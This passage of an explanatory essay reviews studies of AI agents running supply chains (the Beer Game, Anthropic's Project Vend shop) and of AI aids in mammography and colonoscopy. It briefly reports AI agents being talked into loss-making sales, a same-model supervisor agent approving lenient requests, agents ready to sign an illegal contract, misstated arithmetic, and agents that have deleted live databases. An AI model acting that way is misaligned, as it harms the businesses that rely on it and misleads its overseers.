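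This growth in the swings of orders from one end of the chain to the other is the *bullwhip effect*. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, measures it as the ratio of variability between neighbouring stages. Long and colleagues derive how large it must be under a rule like this one. If each firm keeps *θ* weeks of cover and moves its forecast a share *λ* of the way towards each new order, every stage multiplies the variance of random demand by at least

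Γ = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*²/(2 − *λ*)

With four weeks of cover and a quarter-way adjustment, Γ is about 4.1. Over four stages the variance grows about 295-fold, so the factory's orders swing about 17 times as widely as customers' purchases. The formula simplifies the game by allowing negative orders. Shorter delays or slower forecasts reduce the effect. Human players often make it worse by forgetting beer already on its way and ordering it again.

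### Agents against students

Long and colleagues gave all four roles to agents running on the same language model. Each week, each agent read its stock, its backorders and the latest order from downstream, then replied with how much to order. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times and compared the average cost with that of student teams at Georgia Tech, where more than 100 students had played the game. Over 20 weeks, 11 student teams had an average cost of $3,207.

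| Agents' model and aids | Average cost | Compared with students' average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | 266% higher |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | 121% higher |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | 33% lower |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | 35% lower |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with demand data and a budget limit | $1,063 | 67% lower |
| Small Qwen model | $728 | 77% lower |
| Small Qwen model, with demand data and a budget limit | $652 | 80% lower |

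*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2026), an article by the same team for managers, gave the best result as 67%. The conclusion of the current version of the research paper gives 80%, although the abstract still gives 67%. The students' average and the Llama result have not changed. The difference comes from the small Qwen model in the last two rows. The cost table labels it Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, but the paper's reliability tests use Qwen-3 4B, so it is unclear which model produced the 80% result.

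The students' average is an unreliable benchmark because four of the 11 teams account for about three quarters of the total spending. Teams spent between $695.50 and $8,784.50, with a median of $1,735. GPT-5 mini without aids spent a third less than the student average but more than seven of the teams. The Qwen model with both aids spent less on average than the best student team.

Long and colleagues also excluded a twelfth team as an anomaly because its cost reached $208,920. If someone on that team typed a few extra zeros, the team made the kind of error that automation is supposed to prevent, and excluding it makes the students' results look better than they were. The agents' advantage over people may therefore come less from better routine ordering than from avoiding an occasional disaster.

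The agents may also have had an unfair advantage. Their instructions named the Beer Distribution Game, and its standard demand pattern, in which demand doubles in week 5, is well known. A model might therefore have relied on its training data instead of working out how to respond to a surprise.

Long and colleagues consider the choice of model the most important factor. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut supply chain costs by 70%, but general ability does not explain the ranking, since a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop incurred a third of the costs that GPT-5 mini did. Giving every agent the current week's customer demand also cut costs by 18% to 38%. A five-week history with an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the stronger models did worse with it than with the current figure alone.

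The agents' costs also depended on how the goal was worded. When Long and colleagues told the agents to minimise the weighted average of backorder and holding costs instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. They call the effect on more advanced models negligible, but their table shows that it raised GPT-5 mini's average cost from $2,142 to $2,620 and the Qwen model's from $728 to $1,236. An ordering formula avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on worded instructions.

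### Thirty runs of the same game

An average over 30 runs also doesn't show how much the runs differ. Each model's runs differed only in the model's random choices, yet the standard deviation of total cost ranged from 13% of the mean for GPT-4o mini to 46% for Llama 4 Maverick. These percentages make GPT-4o mini look steadier than it was. The newer GPT-5 mini had a lower average cost but was no more predictable in dollar terms, with a standard deviation of $906 compared with $891 for GPT-4o mini.

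Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke the ordering rules more than 25% of the time. The managers' article says they failed to give their decisions in the required format. That would make this one of the less dangerous errors, because a program can detect an unreadable answer at once and request another, but it would accept a mistaken order for 68 cases if the format was right.

Long and colleagues plotted every order from 30 games played by Qwen-3 4B to see where the differences between runs came from. The retailer's orders barely varied from run to run. The wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and the factory's most of all. The spread at each firm also widened over the weeks, because a slightly different order in week 6 leaves the firm with different stock in week 9, which changes its next order. Long and colleagues call this growth of run-to-run differences, up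 the chain and over time, *agent bullwhip*. It concerns differences between games that start out the same, unlike the ordinary bullwhip effect, which describes swings within a single game.

The agents' orders drifted apart even without the jump in demand, when customers wanted four cases every week. With a fixed formula, all four firms would have ordered four cases every week.

The mathematics of the ordinary bullwhip explains the growth. Suppose each agent's target for its stock is off by a random amount each week, with the same variance *σ*² at every firm. In a simplified model, the variance of the retailer's orders between runs is 2*σ*². The factory inherits the errors of the three firms below it, each of them amplified on the way up, so its variance is at least

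2*σ*²(1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³)

With the Γ of about 4.1 from the worked example, that is 93 times the retailer's variance.

The usual way to reduce randomness in a model's answers is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, and the runs still varied widely. They conclude that the model has no stable method of ordering. It overreacts to backorders and fails to account for beer already on its way, and asking it again produces the same errors.

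That explanation is incomplete, because a model that made the same mistake every time would produce identical runs. Voting removes randomness only where one answer is clearly more likely than the others. If the model is about equally likely to order 8 cases or 20, the most common of 100 answers may be 8 in one run and 20 in the next. The chain then amplifies the remaining differences. If voting cut *σ*² to a tenth at every firm, the factory's variance would still be 93 times the retailer's.

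### Budget limits and further training

A guardrail blocks extreme orders without improving the judgement behind them. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed. In the 20-week game, this cut GPT-5 mini's average cost by a quarter, GPT-4o mini's by 39% and Llama 4 Maverick's by 41%. It cut the small Qwen model's by only 3%, presumably because that model placed few extreme orders. Even with a budget, GPT-4o mini's cost was $4,351, more than a third above the students' average.

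The later tests used a budget of twice the total customer demand. Customers want 184 cases over the 25 weeks of the standard game, so an agent could buy 368 if each case counts as one unit of budget. The order for 68 cases in the worked example would pass, but a sixth order of that size would not. The budget therefore stops an agent that keeps overordering, while a cap on order size would stop a single extreme order.

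This budget relies on knowing total demand in advance, which no real firm does. A limit based on last year's sales could block a justified order if demand tripled, and a looser limit would let more bad orders through. Long and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the limit is hard when demand is uncertain.

Their other remedy was to train Qwen-3 4B on the game. The model played groups of simulated games with random demand. For each order, the training program added up the costs that followed and compared the total with the totals for the same firm's orders in the same week of the other games in the group. It then adjusted the model to make orders with lower-than-average costs more likely. The researchers tested the trained model on the standard pattern, in which demand jumps from four to eight.

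| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks, 30 runs | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Untrained, with budget limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Trained | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The budget limit alone achieved about the same relative steadiness as training did, but at a higher average cost. After training, no firm ordered 100 or more cases in any week of any run, even without a limit. Adding a budget limit to the trained model brought little further benefit.

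The training worked only when a single model learned from all four positions in the chain. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the results were worse than with no training. They attribute this to the loss of system-wide feedback. But in the best version of the shared training, each order's score counted only the costs of the firm that placed it too, so the benefit seems to come from pooling the four firms' experience in one model. Either way, the shared training would be hard to copy in real supply chains, where the four firms are usually separate companies that do not share their costs.

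### Beer that is already on its way

A second study, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at what the agents get wrong. The researchers ran the Beer Game with DeepSeek and GPT models, including GPT-5, and repeated each set-up 32 times. Weekly demand was a random number between 0 and 8, with a constant average. Since there was no lasting shift in demand to respond to, the researchers expected no bullwhip effect, but the variance of orders still rose by 74% to 82% along the chain.

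Part of the cause was short-sightedness about beer already on order. A case that will arrive next week should reduce an order as much as a case already on the shelf. A distributor that is 20 cases short but has 20 on the way needs no extra beer, and if it ignores those 20, it will order another 20 every week until they arrive. *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, a shorter account by Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), reports a statistical analysis of how much weight the agents gave to beer on order and beer in stock. In every set-up the agents gave less weight to beer on order, which is the mistake people make in the same game.

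Replacing a single upstream agent with a stronger model lowered that firm's costs but raised total costs across the chain. A company that looked only at the accounts of the department that bought the upgrade would consider it a success.

Jiang and colleagues found that the agents' orders were much steadier than people's. Most of the gap came from a few human teams that did very badly and raised the average, as also happened with the students at Georgia Tech. Without shared information, the average variance of orders was between 29 and 58 for the agents and above 1,000 in both comparison groups of human players. The medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for the people.

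Showing every agent the stock and backorders of the other firms reduced the variance in all four types of team. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) summarises a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue in which sharing stock information also eased the bullwhip effect among human players, without eliminating it. But Long and colleagues found that such information helped their agents little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. The two agent studies used different models and patterns of demand, and neither shows which difference matters, so a firm would have to test information sharing on its own system.

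Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple formula that adjusts each firm's target stock to its recent average demand. It produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. They count this against the formula because they wanted to imitate human behaviour, including its mistakes, but for someone running a warehouse it is a reason to use the formula.

Long and colleagues' cost tables compare agents with students but not with an ordering formula, so the 80% figure does not show that agents order better than the software many firms already have. According to their article for managers, the newer models often applied the standard textbook rule of ordering up to a target. If so, the best agents were approximating a calculation that a spreadsheet does exactly every time. An agent might still be worth its cost where the formula has no data, for example by reading a supplier's email about a strike.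 The Beer Game does not test this, because it has no emails or strikes, and it also has only one product, no spoilage and no promotions.

Most of the reliability tests used small models, so the results may not hold for larger or newer ones. *EnterpriseBench*, a September 2026 test of agents on business tasks, includes a harsher Beer Game in which demand jumps from 100 units to 400. One agent runs the retailer while fixed formulas run the other three firms, which is closer to how a company would introduce an agent into an existing chain.

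### A shop in an office

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the AI safety company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop with real stock and real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and managed the stock.

Only a written instruction limited the size of Claudius's orders. Under the instructions, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the agent could store about 30 of each product and was not to order far more than that. A budget limit in the Beer Game blocks an order regardless of what the agent decides, but a written instruction works only if the agent follows it. Claudius lost money in this first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

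The latest results come from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, could always see what it had paid for each item, and also had shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. In Anthropic's view, one of the most effective changes was a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Prices went up and promised delivery times grew longer, but both became more realistic.

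A second agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A supervisor that runs on the same model as the agent it oversees fails for much the same reason as a vote among 100 answers from one model.

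When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agent Cash was also unreliable at arithmetic. A language model can write down a number without calculating it. In one message, Cash put the gap between a revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20 at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

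People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. Claudius could not pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. That safeguard was missing where agents have deleted live databases. The improvement is also hard to attribute to the newer models, because Anthropic changed the tools, the instructions and the set of agents as well, and ran no comparable shop with a human manager. The customers changed too. Anthropic reports that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, so it handed the agent over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free.

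## Breast screening and colonoscopy with AI

An error in medical monitoring can stay hidden for years, whereas a shop that orders too little finds out within days. Radiologists who read screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) look for rare signs of disease among many normal images. Endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, do much the same. In Sweden, pairs of radiologists reading without software find cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women screened. Bainbridge thought people were bad at monitoring much like this, and the typical failure is the omission error.

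### One reader or two

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes how a program gave every examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas on the images for them. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study of the same program, scans that scored 1 to 9 in the trial went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two.

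The risk score directs the second reading to the scans most likely to show cancer. In the Norwegian data, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10 on the version of the software that MASAI used. MASAI cut the reading workload by 44%, which means that about 12% of the scans in the AI group had a second reading if every scan in the standard group had exactly two. On these figures, roughly an eighth of the scans contained seven-eighths of the cancers that screening could find. This estimate is rough because it combines data from Norway and Sweden.

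Sorting the scans may also change how radiologists read them. Perhaps one in 25 scans with a score of 10 shows a cancer, compared with one in 200 overall. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that a radiologist reading a batch of these high-scoring scans starts to call images suspicious more readily, without noticing. That could increase both the cancers found and the false alarms.

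### More cancers found at screening

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists, and later excluded 19 of them. In an interim safety analysis of about the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) found no reason to halt the trial.

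The table also includes counts from ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* and group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
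| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The increase in cancers found is well established. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the ratio between the two detection rates as 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.51. This interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, lies entirely above 1. A false positive in this trial is a woman whom the clinic called back for further tests and who turned out not to have breast cancer. Since the two false-positive rates were so close, the radiologists did not find the extra cancers simply by raising many more false alarms.

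### Is the 12% reduction real?

The number of cancers found does not show how many the readers missed, so the researchers waited two years and counted the *interval cancers*. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Some were visible on the scan, and others developed afterwards. Interval cancers are typically more aggressive than those found at screening, so the aim is to have as few as possible.

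The trial mainly tested whether the AI-supported method could keep interval cancers to an acceptable level with far fewer readings. In this kind of test, called a *non-inferiority* test, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method may be, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. The MASAI researchers set the margin at 20%, so the interval cancer rate with AI could be up to 1.2 times the standard rate. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20, though only slightly.

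The widely reported 12% reduction in interval cancers comes from the ratio of 0.88, but the trial did not establish that reduction. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes the difference as non-significant. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes the researchers as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority". By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

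The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the standard group. This 27% difference amounts to 16 women and could also be due to chance.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the AI group over the following two years. In total, the AI group had 420 known cancers and the standard group had 355, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal. Part of the gap may be chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round, and finding them sooner is the aim of early detection. Others may be cases of *overdiagnosis*, the detection of a cancer that grows so slowly it would never have harmed the woman, who is then treated unnecessarily.

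The expert panel thinks overdiagnosis is the less likely explanation because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The next screening round would help to settle the matter, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI found them early.

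The improvement in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, depends on the same question. Sensitivity was 73.8% in the standard group and 80.5% in the AI group, a statistically significant difference. But each extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, whether or not it would ever have caused symptoms. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from extra detections without a matching fall in interval cancers.

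The most important finding in practice is probably that screening was non-inferior with a little over half the readings. It did not produce an unacceptable number of interval cancers, and it found more cancers at screening. The result is limited to one program, one make of mammography machine and one screening round. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who adds that the trial's readers had moderate to high experience and that it did not assess cost-effectiveness.

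### Radiologists who saw a wrong rating

An earlier laboratory experiment gave reason to expect a worse result. Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings in the breast. Each image appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. According to Inside Precision Medicine, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

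Inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating almost 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' practice, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. Expertise therefore reduced automation bias but did not remove it. Because the figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, part of the gap may be help from the correct suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones.

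The bias found in the laboratory is compatible with MASAI's success partly because the laboratory suggestions were wrong so often. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, an experienced radiologist with the accuracy reported above would get about 71% of the ratings right. If only one suggestion in 50 were wrong, the same radiologist, just as easily misled, would get about 81% right because there would be fewer errors to follow. It is unknown how often Transpara, the program used in MASAI, misled radiologists, because the trial counted cancers in each group and not the errors behind each reading. Some of the 82 interval cancers may well be cases in which a low score reassured the radiologist.

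The form of the advice also differed. In Cologne, the supposed AI answered the same question as the radiologist, who could simply copy its answer. A risk score and a mark on the image show where to look but leave the radiologist to decide whether the woman needs further tests. This might reduce copying, though nobody has compared the two forms of advice within the trial.

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists reading without software, who also missed cancers. The trial tested only whether the new arrangement missed more. Automation bias can make reading with AI worse than it could be and still leave it at least as good as reading in pairs without it.

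The main weakness is that the software can give a cancer a low score. Only one radiologist then reads the scan, and seeing the low score and perhaps no mark may make that radiologist less careful. In the Norwegian data, 55% of interval cancers had scores below 10. Many of these may not have been visible on the scan, in which case a second reader would have missed them too. A newer version of the software raised the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%, but did not raise the share for interval cancers. Installing an update therefore changes which women get a second reader, so a hospital cannot assume it will get the same results as MASAI.

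### Colonoscopy with the software on

In a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while inspecting the wall, which usually takes about ten minutes. The doctor is looking for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer and that can be removed on the spot. Hospitals can't count the adenomas a doctor misses, so they track the *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

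The software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, the general term for such growths. The doctor decides what to do. Unlike the MASAI software, this software doesn't sort patients, so every patient still has one doctor.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI software and 36.7% without it. The gain was much smaller for advanced growths, which doctors found in 12.7% of patients with the software and 11.5% without it in the 22 studies that reported them. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against the software because there was too little evidence on whether patients would get fewer cancers or live longer.

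Results in ordinary practice have not always matched those in the trials. Zhou's department at Stanford tried a system for three months but did not keep it. The department found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the system and 41.8% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Detection after AI arrived in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, were the first to test how doctors perform without polyp-detection software after working with it. They used a randomised trial already under way at four Polish clinics that had installed the software at the end of 2021. In the trial, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before installation with examinations on AI-off days in the three months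 after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

The study covered 1,443 examinations without AI by 19 endoscopists, who had about 28 years of experience on average and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

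Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software rely on it too much and become less motivated and focused when it is off. Zhou cites an experiment that fits this explanation, in which people watching colonoscopy videos moved their gaze a shorter distance across the image when the software was on. Doctors who have learned to wait for the software to draw a box may search less thoroughly when it is off.

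But a before-and-after comparison also reflects everything else that changed between autumn and winter. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, which freed appointments for patients on the waiting list. Eligible examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that doctors may have found less because they were tired or hurried. This is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic examinations. Some of the extra ones may have replaced screening work the doctors were no longer doing, so their total workload may have risen by less than the count did.

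The change in patients is harder to dismiss. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62 before, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the estimated effect barely changed. They could not adjust properly for the reason for the examination, since it was unknown for 37% of patients. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important gap.

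Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had initially been highest, from 39.7% to 27.6% at one of them. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly regression to the mean, the drift towards the average that also complicated Zara's results. But regression alone would have raised the rates at the two low-scoring clinics, and those fell slightly.

The examinations done with AI are a further reason for caution. After the software was installed, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before installation. If only their unaided skill had declined, working software should have brought detection back to the old level or above it. A change in the patients would have lowered detection both with and without AI. The drop may be due to chance, but it fits a change in patients at least as well as a loss of skill.

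Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Either change would worsen their unaided performance, but a change of habit is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues do not consider this harmful as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong.

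In a reply printed with that letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori call their study "hypothesis-generating" and say better trials must determine whether the effect is real. They do not claim to have ruled out the alternative explanations.

### Later tests in Norway and Japan

Mori is also an author of the closest later test, which found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure avoids waiting for laboratory results but relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

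| Examinations with at least one finding | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on and made no measurable difference to the experienced ones. Neither group's detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. The apparent improvement among inexperienced doctors, from 31.9% to 36.3%, nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor performed each examination.

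In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI exposure were 0.69 times what they had been before. For the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the corresponding ratio for polyps was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This change was not significant, and the interval makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. The evidence for the inexperienced group is weaker because three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

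Both results can be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without the software, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether by the final measurement. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after a doctor stops using AI. If so, the Norwegian result offers little reassurance to a hospital that keeps the software and occasionally has to work without it, since its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

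In a three-year Japanese study, Okumura and colleagues measured doctors who continued to use the software in some of their examinations. Their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports no sign of decline in detection without AI. They think some doctors may even have learned from the software, although three years is also long enough to improve for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI performed better on their own, but the study included only six endoscopists.

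Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the Japanese data doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without the software but only 0.7% of those examined with it. They suggest that the software's boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura and colleagues reply that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, large enough for doctors to find without the software, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study did not record. The numbers were also small, with 31 cancers found without the software and 16 with it. The point about size does not quite answer Henry and East, because the software could still distract doctors from cancers they would otherwise find unaided. The data cannot settle the dispute because the patients were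 not assigned at random.

### Weighing the gain against the loss

For a clinic that uses the software in only some examinations, the total depends on how many. Suppose the pooled trials are right that the software adds 8 points to the detection rate while it is on, and the Polish study is right that doctors lose 6 points while it is off. If *p* is the share of examinations with the software, the clinic's detection rate changes by

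8*p* − 6(1 − *p*)

This is positive when *p* is above 6/14, or about 43%. A clinic that used the software in every examination would find more adenomas than before, but one that used it in a third of examinations would find fewer.

The two figures may not be independent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors in earlier trials had also become worse at working without AI, because they were using it in their other examinations. Part of the trials' 8-point gain would then be recovery of a loss the software had caused. If that loss were the full 6 points, the software would add only 2 points to the original rate, and the break-even share would rise to 75%. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used the software. If the Norwegian result holds more generally, there is no lasting loss to offset, but also little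 gain for experienced doctors.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track detection with and without AI separately and schedule regular work or simulator sessions with the software off. Bainbridge likewise advised that operators spend part of each shift in manual control, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite similar losses of manual skill among airline pilots. Separate figures are useful because a hospital that looked only at its overall detection rate could miss a decline in unaided work. The case for AI-off sessions is less certain. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still performed nearly half of their examinations without it, and detection fell in those examinations. If the software caused that fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

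## Experiments in which the machine's advice is wrong

The Swedish breast-screening trial could not show how often the software misled radiologists. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in the advice, as they did with the mammograms in Cologne. The first such measurements came from a simulated cockpit in the 1990s.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared two groups of students doing a simulated flying task, one with a computer that monitored the instruments and one without. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the set-up. Each of the 80 students flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. The map and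 gauges produced 100 events over the eight flights. Half of the students had the computer, which announced events and recommended what to do.

The aid failed to flag six events, and on six other occasions it made a recommendation that the map or gauges contradicted. The researchers had told the students that the aid might make either kind of error and that the instruments were always accurate. The students could therefore have caught all 12 errors by checking the instruments.

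Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65%). Only one of them followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six. On average, they guessed that the aid was right a little over 80% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they did not follow it out of exaggerated faith. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments missed more events and followed more wrong recommendations.

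An article in Aviation Today (2000) presented these error rates as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. The experiment also supports using the aid when all 100 events are counted. The figures below come from Skitka's averages, except for the 6.0, which is calculated by subtraction.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
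| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong recommendation | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid prevented about 11 errors per student and added about six, so the total fell from roughly 16 to 11. On average, each correct announcement prevented about an eighth of an error, and each failure added about half of one. At those rates, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events. This estimate assumes that all errors matter equally and that students would trust a less reliable aid just as much, which they probably would not.

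False automated warnings can mislead professional pilots as well as students with a few minutes' practice. Aviation Today describes a test in which airline-style displays showed pilots a false engine-fire message during a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

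In medicine, Goddard and colleagues (2012) pooled earlier studies and estimated that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so clinicians who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong if the software gave them wrong advice on all 100. The students' error rate rose much more, from 3% to 41%, but they hardly ever missed an event unaided, so a couple of extra misses each were enough to multiply it.

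### Forty-four doctors and six written cases

A chatbot's fluent sentences may make its errors harder to spot than a wrong message on a cockpit display. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training protects doctors from such errors. The study recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to phrase questions to them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

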